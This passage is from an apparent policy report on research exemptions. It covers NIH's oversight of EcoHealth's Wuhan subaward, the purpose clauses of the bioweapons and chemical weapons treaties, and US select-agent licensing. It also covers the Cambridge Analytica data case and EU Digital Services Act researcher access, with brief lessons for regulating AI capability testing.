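NIAID had excused the project based on a prediction, so it made sense to set a condition in case the prediction was wrong, but NIAID handled that condition carelessly. It left the condition out of the fourth-year award notice, by mistake according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which records the department's later case against EcoHealth. In June 2018, NIAID put a different version in the fifth-year notice. EcoHealth now had to notify NIAID "immediately" if a virus outgrew natural strains by more than 1 log, and further work might need review by the HHS panel, but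 the notice no longer required EcoHealth to stop in the meantime. Neither version specified how to measure growth, and the auditors found no evidence that NIAID had explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give notice.

### What EcoHealth reported, and when

EcoHealth filed its fourth-year report on time in April 2018. The fifth-year report was due by the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth did not file it until 3 August 2021, after NIH asked for it. The report described a mouse experiment in which some hybrid viruses killed substantially more of the animals and showed more than a 1-log (tenfold) increase in viral activity. NIH concluded that EcoHealth should have reported these results immediately.

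EcoHealth disagreed, saying the fourth-year report had already described the same experiment, so NIH had known about the result since 2018. It also said NIH had misread the data. The laboratory had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, including material from dead and incomplete viruses, and had not measured the amount of infectious virus. According to EcoHealth, the hybrids had higher counts only early in the experiment, the number of mice was small, and nobody repeated the work.

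The auditors did not assess the science, but they agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notice. If the fourth-year report did contain the result, as EcoHealth says, NIH staff had it for more than three years without querying it. According to HHS's summary, the final report by Democrats on the House coronavirus subcommittee found that the data in both reports arguably exceeded the limit.

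EcoHealth said the report was late because NIH's online system had locked it out once NIH renewed the grant. NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president and the grant's lead scientist, had given a simpler explanation in an October 2021 email: "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to". That assumption was wrong because, as Lauer (2021) explained in NIH's letter asking for the missing report, after a renewal the agency treats this report as the annual report for the last year of the old grant.

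### The missing notebooks

NIH experts compared the two reports and thought they probably described different experiments. To check, NIH asked EcoHealth on 5 November 2021 for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth had no copies, because the Wuhan Institute had created and kept them. EcoHealth forwarded the letter to the institute, and did so again when NIH repeated the request in January 2022, but received no answer. NIH ended the institute's subaward in August 2022.

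Federal rules gave NIH a right to see the records of both EcoHealth and the institute. Accounts differ on whether EcoHealth's contract with the institute secured that right. The auditors wrote that EcoHealth's subaward agreements allowed it to examine the recipients' records, but NIH wrote in its letter ending the subaward that the agreement lacked the access clause the rules required.

A better clause might not have helped by the time NIH asked for the notebooks. NIH had ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the institute in April 2020, more than 18 months earlier, so EcoHealth could no longer threaten to withhold money. EcoHealth told the auditors that political tension between China and the United States had also effectively shut down communication with the Wuhan scientists. The auditors accepted that the institute's lack of cooperation after the outbreak had limited what EcoHealth could do.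 HHS was more critical and faulted EcoHealth for merely passing on letters. Daszak had testified that EcoHealth was not required to have access to the original notebooks.

In 2018, EcoHealth was still paying the laboratory and meeting its scientists, and it could have asked for copies of the pages supporting its report. Even a determined effort to get them in 2021 could well have failed.

### The Inspector General's audit

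The audit, published in January 2023, criticised NIH as well as EcoHealth. NIH took nearly two years to ask for the fifth-year report, and for more than five years it failed to notice that EcoHealth was not disclosing its subawards. When NIH tried to end the grant in April 2020, it gave "for convenience" as the reason, which the regulations did not allow, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH withdrew the termination in July and suspended the grant instead. The auditors took no position on whether NIH should have sent the research to the HHS panel.

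The auditors found that all 11 of the EcoHealth subaward agreements subject to the current rules lacked some required information. They also identified $89,171 in costs that the grants should not have covered, including staff bonuses, tuition fees and excess overheads charged by the Wuhan Institute. EcoHealth repaid the money but disputed some items. It said that the sum was about 1% of its NIH funding and that NIH owed it $126,391 in unpaid costs. These financial problems were minor compared with the missing safety information.

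The auditors partly blamed the government's rules, which leave a grant's first recipient to monitor the second. That monitoring depends on the second recipient's cooperation, which a foreign government can end.

NIH promised to define "immediate notification" within 90 days of the audit. In July 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed the recommendation to define the term as open, although the policy issued that month gives scientists 24 hours to report work that may be dangerous gain-of-function research.

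In August 2026 David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIAID, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the government (Associated Press, *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records*, 2026). The scheme was meant to evade public-records requests for communications about coronavirus research grants, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General (*Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty to Charges Connected to Concealing Federal*, 2026).

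### Suspension and debarment

In September 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan Institute from federal funding for ten years. The institute had not contested the decision. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and debarred it on 17 January 2025. The five-year ban runs from the suspension to 14 May 2029. Such bans usually last no more than three years. HHS decided Daszak's case separately, in its *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

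The department's reasons were the lack of immediate notice, the late report, the failure to pursue the notebooks, and EcoHealth's claims about the lockout and the repeated experiment. EcoHealth replied that it had dismissed Daszak that month, was appointing an independent monitor, and would no longer conduct or fund research on recombinant viruses, which combine genetic material from different sources. It would also require the organizations it paid to report to it at least a month before its own deadlines. The HHS official in charge wrote that the changes "came too late" and doubted that they were genuine.

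The bans keep federal money away from both organisations and may make other grant holders more careful. They did not produce the notebooks.

### Whether the usual remedies would have worked

NIH's terms already made the duties bind every later recipient, which is the most common proposal. But EcoHealth was responsible for notifying NIH, and it learned the results from the laboratory. If the Wuhan scientists told EcoHealth late, or didn't recognise that a virus had crossed the limit, NIH would hear late or not at all. Requiring the laboratory to notify NIH directly would have removed one source of delay, but NIH would still have needed a way to enforce the requirement.

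In May 2025, NIH stopped issuing new awards that contained foreign subawards. Under the replacement structure, each foreign partner receives its own NIH award, according to the University of Pittsburgh. This applies to grant applications submitted from 25 May 2026, according to the *Washington Update* from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB). NIH can now demand records from a foreign laboratory and stop its payments without going through an American intermediary. But the lead institution still compiles the scientific report for the whole project, according to Rutgers University (2026), so one organisation may still be describing experiments that another carried out.

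A direct contract also helps only if the agency uses it. An earlier report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports*, found that NIH never received about three-quarters of the audit reports due from foreign bodies it funded directly. NIH had 224 such recipients in the 2022 financial year, and the new structure will add more. A direct contract would not necessarily have given NIH access to the Wuhan notebooks in 2021 either, after the payments had stopped and the institute had ceased to cooperate.

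NIH (2025) did not apply the change to payments for foreign consultants or purchases of unique equipment from foreign suppliers, and it did not rewrite existing awards at the time. It planned to extend the policy to subawards within the United States, but so far it appears to have taken a smaller step, requiring prior approval from June 2026 for domestic subawards added to a project after the award, according to Granted AI's *NIH Now Requires Prior Approval for New Domestic Subawards Starting June 2026*.

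Regulators tend to use audit rights and access to original records only after something has gone wrong, when the laboratory may have good reasons not to cooperate. For risky experiments, it would be safer to collect copies of the original records with each annual report, before releasing the next payment. If NIH had held the notebook pages behind the fourth-year report, it could have compared them with the fifth-year report without asking anyone in Wuhan. This would cost money, and laboratories would want their unpublished work kept confidential. It would also achieve little unless officials read the records, and NIH took almost two years to ask for a report it was already owed.

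### Consequences for AI rules

An exemption for AI research could fail in the same way. A regulator might let a university study a model's hacking ability without the usual duties, provided the university stops and reports if the model breaks into more than five of the ten computers on a test network. If the university pays a contractor to run the tests and the model breaks into eight, the contractor would know first, but only the university would have to tell the regulator. The rule would need to bind the contractor too, set a deadline in hours, and define what counts as breaking in. Without that definition, the university and the regulator could argue about the measurement, as EcoHealth and NIH did about virus growth.

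The case does not show how a company would behave if it wanted to exploit a research exemption, because EcoHealth was not trying to get a product past a regulator. NIH's power over the research came from its grant, whereas a regulator has no grant to withdraw from a privately funded AI laboratory and would need a statute. A statute could directly bind the laboratory's contractors in the regulator's own country, even without a contract between them and the regulator. That would make enforcement easier than it was against a Chinese government laboratory.

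Records of AI tests are mostly digital, so a regulator could receive copies automatically during the research. But models are also easy to copy, so a university that shares a model's files may not know who has them a month later. NIH, by contrast, knew from the first award notice that the Wuhan Institute would take part in the research.

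## Peaceful-purpose clauses in biological and chemical weapons law

NIH could apply its limit on virus growth only to research it funded. The law on biological and chemical weapons binds governments, companies and individuals, no matter who funds the work. It can't ban the materials outright, because vaccine makers need dangerous germs and some poisons are also medicines, so it exempts work with a peaceful purpose.

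"Peaceful" purposes include commercial work. A drug company that grows anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine qualifies on the same terms as a university and doesn't need to work through one. The danger is false or doubtful claims about purpose, and the best-documented ones came from governments and organizations working for them.

### Article I and section 175

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The first part of Article I forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins unless the types and quantities are justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as a vaccine does.) The second part, which doesn't mention peaceful purposes, forbids weapons,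 equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

The first part is a purpose test that also relies on physical evidence. A vaccine study can justify a few test tubes of anthrax bacteria but not a tonne of dried spores. The treaty doesn't specify permitted amounts, however. *Biological Threat Assessment*, by the arms control researcher Jonathan Tucker, explains that a definition based on purpose keeps the treaty from becoming outdated as technology changes, but leaves open how much of a lethal germ a country may keep for testing its defences.

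Congress wrote the treaty into criminal law in 1990, in section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a germ, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The original definition of that phrase excluded peaceful purposes. In October 2001, Congress added "bona fide research" to the acceptable purposes. It also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a germ, toxin or delivery system of a type or quantity that no such purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can bring this charge without proving that the owner planned a weapon.

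The section doesn't define "bona fide research", which roughly means research in good faith, and it doesn't require a university post or a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes the peaceful-purpose wording as an exemption. But Congress put that wording inside the definition of the crime, so the prosecutor must normally show that no peaceful purpose exists. This is fair in a criminal trial but a poor way to supervise laboratories, because scientists know far more about their work than outsiders do.

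### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while it was preparing a much larger weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces Biopreparat to a top-secret 1971 edict that gave priority to military biotechnology. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

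Biopreparat looked like a state pharmaceutical enterprise, and was partly one. About half its staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Kenneth Alibek (1998), its former first deputy director, told Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* that the whole weapons programme employed more than 60,000 people at its height and that Biopreparat accounted for over half of its staff and facilities. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how other institutes did weapons work under the cover of the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

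The laboratories' civilian form hid their purpose but not their existence. Real vaccine projects explained why an institute had dangerous germs and the equipment to grow them. Alibek described overseeing a plan to move the official smallpox collection to an institute doing weapons research, so that the institute would have a plausible reason to handle the virus. Officials would describe the institute's genetic engineering as vaccine research. Some factories made no weapons in peacetime but could switch to making them quickly if war was coming, so even a tour that concealed nothing might have found only civilian production.

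Nobody had a right to such a tour. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) points out that the convention, unlike other arms control treaties, has no provisions for verification. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned most of what they know from defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and then Alibek in 1992. American and British teams visited Biopreparat sites from 1991 under a separate agreement, but the programme was still running, and Alibek said the Soviets covered up the evidence as best they could. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed to outsiders, and later officials again called the work defensive.

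Inspectors would have struggled to judge purpose from research alone. When Alibek read Russian smallpox papers in the 1990s, he thought they continued the weapons work he had once supervised, but he conceded that each could pass as vaccine or defence research and that he couldn't be certain of the intent. Quantities would have been much better evidence. By his account, the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax in weapon form, which no vaccine programme needs. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention already covered quantities, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could measure them.

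The Soviet side had a similar problem with American promises. President Nixon had ended the United States' offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 four Soviet officials toured its former buildings, which were becoming cancer laboratories. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that the KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories, at mandatory briefings, that the American programme continued. He thinks General Yefim Smirnov, the Soviet programme's chief advocate, probably argued that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies. The claim was false, but the convention gave the United States no agreed way to disprove it.

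### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in *The New York Times* on 4 September 2001, revealed three secret American projects. In each, the government built, or planned to build, part of a biological threat to find out how serious the threat was. This makes the projects the closest precedent for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models.

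- Clear Vision ran from 1997 to 2000. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale. It couldn't obtain one, so it built a model without a fuse and some other parts. Battelle, a non-profit research contractor based in Ohio, tested the model with a harmless substitute for germs.
- Bacchus, in 1999 and 2000, was a Pentagon project. Its staff assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. The factory made only harmless substitutes.
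- Jefferson included a plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to know whether the vaccine for American soldiers worked against it, and Russia had not supplied a sample. Battelle was to make the strain.

Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said on the day of the report that nobody in the United States had yet made the anthrax strain, but that the government planned to proceed after more legal review (International Information Programs, *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001).

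Battelle's non-profit status did not affect whether this work was defensive. A status test that favoured non-profits over companies would have allowed the bomb tests without scrutiny. Battelle later won the contract to run the government's biodefence analysis centre at Fort Detrick in December 2006, according to CISSM's *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019).

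### Whether the projects broke the treaty

CIA lawyers concluded that Clear Vision was lawful because its intent was defensive, and several departments agreed in a review led by a White House lawyer. Article I of the treaty doesn't mention research, and a 1969 White House memorandum, which predates the treaty, had allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where necessary to plan defences. Section 175 of American criminal law also supported the government's case because, unlike the treaty, it lets a peaceful purpose excuse a delivery system as well as a germ. Christian Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, thinks this difference may have led officials to believe that Clear Vision was legitimate.

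Critics relied on the second part of Article I. Enemark argues that "designed" refers to how an object was engineered, not to what its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, a bomb copied from a Soviet weapon is a forbidden means of delivery, whatever the reason for copying it. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, said the wording was stricter because allowing delivery devices for defence would have let countries build every component of a weapon and call it defensive.

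A second White House memorandum, from 1975, listed the defensive activities the treaty permitted. Tucker notes that the list included "vulnerability studies" but did not authorise creating new germs or weapons techniques to assess a threat.

Leonard's comments don't fully support either side. He told *The New York Times* that the secret research, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal", and he objected mainly to the secrecy. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, was harsher, calling the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

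On Clear Vision, the text favours the critics. The best defence is that a model without a fuse was not a weapon or a means of delivery, an argument that does not depend on the project's defensive purpose. Bacchus is harder to judge because its plant made a harmless product but needed only a dangerous germ to make a harmful one. Jefferson has the strongest legal case because purpose matters under the first part of Article I. Russian scientists had already published the work, and the American plan was to make a gram or less. Even so, Clarke went too far when she said that the convention allows "small, limited quantities" of a known agent, because those words are not in Article I. No court or treaty body has settled the question.

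Other governments could use the same argument. In a 1998 newspaper interview, which Alibek submitted to Congress, the Russian general Valentin Yevstigneyev said that a Soviet military site had made copies of American bombs because "we had to learn how to evaluate the biological situation" if an enemy used them. The CIA's reason for Clear Vision was very similar. A European official told Brugger that the American disclosures would make it easier for others to pass off their own work as biodefence.

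### Who decides that work is defensive

In 2001 the agencies that ran the projects also judged whether they were legal. The Pentagon didn't report Bacchus to the White House, and former officials told Miller and her colleagues that nobody briefed President Clinton on any of the programmes. The United States also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another. Tucker warned that lawyers may come under pressure to find loopholes when their own agency has money and prestige at stake. He wanted a board from several agencies to review all such work, including the most secret.

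The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009) reports on a February 2008 meeting at which officials from five countries compared their compliance methods. The US Department of Homeland Security had the most formal method. Scientists filled in a checklist, a compliance office sorted about 150 projects a year by level of concern, and work could generally begin only after a senior committee approved it. Significant changes to a project required a new review. The Pentagon let projects go ahead unless someone stopped them.

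Canada briefed three non-governmental experts with security clearances on every biological and chemical defence project, including classified work, and the experts published a yearly report on the unclassified projects. The German armed forces went further towards openness by doing no classified biodefence research.

The participants largely agreed that a laboratory should have to show that its work is justified, rather than be presumed compliant until someone proves otherwise. This would reverse the burden of proof, which section 175 puts on the prosecutor. They disagreed about independent review. Many thought it would be slow, and unnecessary because colleagues would notice and report a violation. Others replied that agencies have an inherent conflict of interest when they review themselves, and proposed outside review only for projects near the limit of what is permitted. Their proposal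 seems better, since informal contacts had failed to tell the White House about a germ factory.

Someone at the meeting also suggested that nobody should make a new germ for threat assessment without credible evidence that someone else has already made it. Jefferson would probably have passed this test, because the Russian paper was such evidence, but a speculative experiment to see what an enemy might one day invent would not. Participants objected that civilian health agencies routinely create new germs in peaceful research, and some doubted that any strict rule could work. But the proposal at least requires evidence about the threat, which a reviewer can examine, instead of a statement about the scientist's motives.

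### Quantity caps in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a similar purpose test. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Unlike the biological treaty, the convention also has a system for checking compliance. Members must declare relevant facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory.

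The tightest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that pose a high weapons risk and have few peaceful uses. It includes nerve agents and also nitrogen mustards, one of which became an early cancer drug. Members may make and use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, within these limits:

| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit | International checks |
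|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | All four | 1 tonne in total at any time | Yearly declarations |
| One government-approved small-scale facility | All four | Within the national tonne, with caps on equipment size | Declaration and inspection |
| One other approved facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Declaration and inspection |
| Further approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Declaration and inspection |
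| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | None |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a university chemist can make 40 grams of a nitrogen mustard in a year for a cancer study without declaration or inspection, although national law may require more. If the chemist wants the same 40 grams to test gas masks, the work has to move to an approved facility, because the small-laboratory exception doesn't cover protective purposes. The convention is strictest about defensive work, which is also the easiest excuse for a weapons maker to give. The 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens did nearly the opposite with its vaccine exclusion.

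Inspectors can check a quantity cap without having to determine anyone's intent. The purpose test still applies below the cap, so making 50 grams of nerve agent for murder is not exempt. The purpose test also covers unlisted chemicals. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. Members did not add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1 until 2019, but the agent was already illegal as a weapon.

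Caps have weaknesses, though. The small-laboratory limit applies to each facility, so a company with twenty laboratories could make almost two kilograms a year without declaring any of it to the inspectors. A drafter worried about companies would apply the limit to the total made by all affiliates. Caps also suit chemicals better than germs, because chemicals have to be manufactured, while a few bacteria can multiply overnight. An AI model is even easier to copy. Some participants at the 2008 meeting expected types and quantities to become less useful as signs of a biological weapons programme.

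### Licensing under the select agent rules

The United States therefore also controls who may have the germs and toxins on its select agent list, through rules that work like a licensing system. A laboratory must register with the government before it possesses a listed agent, and the registration covers named agents, places and people. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks each person who will have access, and an approval lasts at most three years. By June 2004, according to figures Tucker cites, more than 300 facilities and 11,000 people had permission.

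Section 175b of the criminal code reinforces the system by barring "restricted persons" from possessing the agents. Restricted persons include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people convicted of serious crimes and certain nationals of countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism. Possessing an agent without registration, or transferring one to someone the sender has reason to believe is unregistered, can bring up to five years in prison. The transfer offence matters for work done through intermediaries because a registered university can't lawfully pass a select agent to an unregistered company, even if both have a peaceful purpose.

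The regulations exempt particular situations, usually with a deadline, and have no general exemption for research. A hospital laboratory that finds plague bacteria in a patient's sample doesn't need to have registered in advance, but it must report the finding and normally destroy the bacteria or transfer them to a registered laboratory within seven days. A laboratory that receives a sample to test its own accuracy has 90 days. In a public health emergency, the government can exempt a person or organization for 30 days and extend it once, for another 30. Researchers may also hold small amounts of some toxins, up to listed limits, without registering. Anyone who supplies those amounts must first document that the recipient has a legitimate need, which the regulations define with the same peaceful-purpose words as section 175.

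The rule for smallpox is stricter. Under section 175c, it is a crime to make or possess the virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, even for legitimate research, and the minimum sentence is 25 years.

Precise lists have to be kept up to date. Section 175b identifies its agents by referring to federal regulations, and the reference no longer matched them after officials reorganised those regulations. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia therefore dismissed a charge of possessing ricin, a plant toxin. Congress corrected the wording the next year.

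Vetting can't remove the risk from insiders. Tucker argued in 2004 that a trusted scientist was more likely to divert a pathogen than a terrorist was to break in and steal one. The FBI later concluded that an Army biodefence scientist, who died before any trial, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Tucker also thought that tighter security had made biodefence laboratories less open, just when other countries needed reassurance about what went on inside them.

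## Platform data for researchers: Cambridge Analytica and the EU's vetted-researcher rule

In 2014, a person needed only a sufficiently old Facebook app to collect the personal data of millions of users. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built such an app for his research, and he used it to collect data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The European Union has since created a procedure in which a public authority vets researchers for each project before a platform has to give them its internal data.

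### How Kogan collected the data

Kogan joined Cambridge's psychology department in 2012 and ran a small laboratory there. From 2013 he worked with Facebook, which gave him figures on friendships and emoticons, usually as country totals. To get data on individuals as well, he wrote an app for his laboratory. People who took his surveys logged in to Facebook through the app, which copied some of their data and their friends' data. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), his statement to a UK parliamentary committee, he said that 5,000 to 15,000 people took part. He also said that the university's ethics committees had approved the research and that the app's terms described the use as academic.

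In early 2014 Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate SCL Elections became interested in University of Cambridge research that predicted people's personalities from the Facebook pages they "liked". They wanted to use it to help American political campaigns target voters by personality. They first approached David Stillwell, a Cambridge academic who already had a large dataset. He refused, citing data protection, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

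Facebook was about to cut off access to such data. In April 2014 it announced that new apps could no longer collect information about a user's friends, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan already had an app, which Cambridge Analytica lacked.

*Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Phillips of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes what happened next. Kogan registered a company, Global Science Research (GSR), on 29 May 2014, and GSR signed a contract with SCL on 4 June. Kogan then converted his laboratory's app for GSR. A survey firm recruited Americans, who received a few dollars for answering questions and logging in. Kogan used their answers and "likes" to train an algorithm that could score the personalities of their friends, who had not answered any questions. GSR matched the scores to voter records and sent them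 to SCL. The first contract covered 11 states, and a second, in January 2015, covered the other 39.

Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid all the costs, which the FTC put at more than $500,000. Kogan put them at about $800,000, plus £230,000 for the second set of data, and said he took no salary from GSR.

The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 American app users and 50 to 65 million of their friends, including at least 30 million identifiable people in the United States. The best-known figure, 87 million, is Facebook's estimate of the worldwide total. At least one million of those people were in the UK, according to the ICO.

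Before the collection began, GSR removed the references to academic use and the University of Cambridge from the app's terms. The new terms let GSR sell the data and use it "for any purpose". About half the survey participants at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the app displayed a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". It then collected each user's Facebook ID, which links directly to their profile. Participants' friends saw neither the terms nor the promise. Facebook's policy barred developers from using such data commercially, so GSR claimed rights in its terms that Facebook had not given it.

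### What depended on Kogan's university post

Kogan's academic work made him useful to Cambridge Analytica. He knew how to analyse Facebook data, partly because he had worked with Facebook, and he had an app only because his laboratory had needed one. The ICO also found that he had used his University of Cambridge credentials to support what he did.

But Facebook gave the app access to friends' data because the app was old enough, not because Kogan was an academic. Any developer with an app that old had the same access, including the maker of a quiz or a game. The ICO described the data as "provided on a research basis", which fits the app's origin better than the rule that let it keep collecting data. The contract, the money and the recruitment of participants didn't require a university post, whether or not they went through GSR.

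Kogan turned a tool he had built for research into a commercial one, and nobody checked whether its purpose had changed. He did not, strictly speaking, use a research exemption. Selling Stillwell's dataset to a company would have been a clearer case of commercial capture, because people had given that data for academic work.

The University of Cambridge (2018) said it had sought and received assurances from Kogan that his work for GSR used no university resources and no data from his academic research. It allowed staff to run businesses in a private capacity if they had no conflicts of interest. The university knew about the GSR data by 2015, when Kogan applied for ethical approval to use it in his academic research. Reviewers rejected the application, and he was applying again when Facebook demanded that he delete the data. By 2018, the university also knew that he had converted an academic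 app, but it said it had found nothing to contradict his assurances. The app was written for a university laboratory, so this is hard to accept unless such an app doesn't count as a university resource.

Kogan said that GSR had also given his laboratory an anonymised copy of the data for research. Commercially collected data had therefore reached the university, although its reviewers had not approved using such data. In Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’*, a critic, Professor Cooke, pointed out that the university's research code held staff accountable for work they did outside the university.

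### What the regulators found

The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica had processed people's data without valid consent or any other lawful basis. It would have imposed a substantial fine, but the company had gone into administration in May 2018. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law, for letting apps take friends' data without clear consent and for failing to check the apps properly.

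The ICO took no enforcement action against the university, because legally the university had not controlled the data. But the ICO made 42 recommendations after auditing the Psychometrics Centre, where Stillwell worked. The university had deliberately left research data out of its new information register, and the centre had trouble establishing who had seen the personal data in its projects. The ICO suspected that similar problems were widespread in British universities.

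The US FTC found in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users. The company never answered the complaint, so the FTC accepted its staff's account without a contested hearing. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had already agreed to settlements that required them to destroy the data and any algorithms made from it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. Varsity reported that Kogan sued Facebook for defamation over its accusation that he had lied about why he wanted the data.

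Getting the data deleted was difficult. Facebook asked Kogan and SCL to delete it in December 2015, after press reports, and they certified that they had. The ICO later found that Cambridge Analytica had not deleted everything in time and might still have had models built from the data. In a closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) said it couldn't always tell whether data it had found came from Kogan's app.

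Kogan maintained that the scores were nearly useless and were right about all five personality traits for only about 1% of people. That may be true, but the people whose data he took had not agreed to its use.

### What researchers lost

Facebook's 2014 change had already closed the route Kogan used. After the scandal became front-page news in March 2018, Facebook restricted several other interfaces that let outside programs read pages, groups and events. It also suspended many apps linked to academics at the Psychometrics Centre, including Stillwell's, although he had turned Cambridge Analytica down. The ICO was separately investigating a reported data breach involving Stillwell's app, so Facebook may have had good reason to suspend it.

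*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, closed its widely used transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Privacy was not the only motive, since X now charges high fees for access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller noted that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers.

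Researchers who had followed the rules could no longer check the platforms' claims about themselves. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, wanted to know whether hidden payments to influencers had helped candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. In *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), they write that TikTok's research interface was too unreliable for them to get even some of the public posts they needed.

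### The conditions in Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission has designated about 25 such services. They now include ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. For public data, such as posts anyone can read, they apply directly to the platform. They don't need a university job, but they must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks. Systemic risks are broad dangers to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

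For data that the public can't see, a researcher must meet seven conditions, which Ireland's media regulator explains in Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025):

1. The researcher belongs to a research organisation as EU copyright law defines it. Universities qualify, and some civil society groups that do scientific research may also qualify.
2. The researcher is independent from commercial interests. Disclosing such interests is not enough.
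3. The application discloses who is funding the research.
4. The researcher can keep the data secure and confidential, and has described how.
5. The project needs the data requested, for the period requested, and the request is proportionate to its purpose.
6. The research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess what the platform does about them.
7. The researcher commits to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

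The first condition is a status test and the sixth is a purpose test, while the security requirements work much like an activity test. The third condition is milder than a funding test because it doesn't exclude any particular funder, but it gives officials some evidence for judging whether applicants are independent.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect on 29 October 2025. It requires applicants to name each funder and give the amount, type and duration of the support, including grants they have applied for but not yet received. They must also sign a declaration that they are independent from commercial interests "relevant to the specific project".

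The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For most of these platforms, that country is Ireland. The regulator has 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial considerations can affect how the platform provides the data but are not an automatic reason to refuse. If the regulator rejects the platform's objections, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part.

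The regulator also decides how researchers may use the data. It can require them to work inside a secure system that records each person's access and prevents them from taking the data out. Researchers may not share the data outside the approved team, even with peer reviewers, or use it for another project without a new application. The regulator can withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

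### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. They asked for TikTok's public posts, its internal moderation guidelines and data on reported content. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests, which the team had not explained in enough detail.

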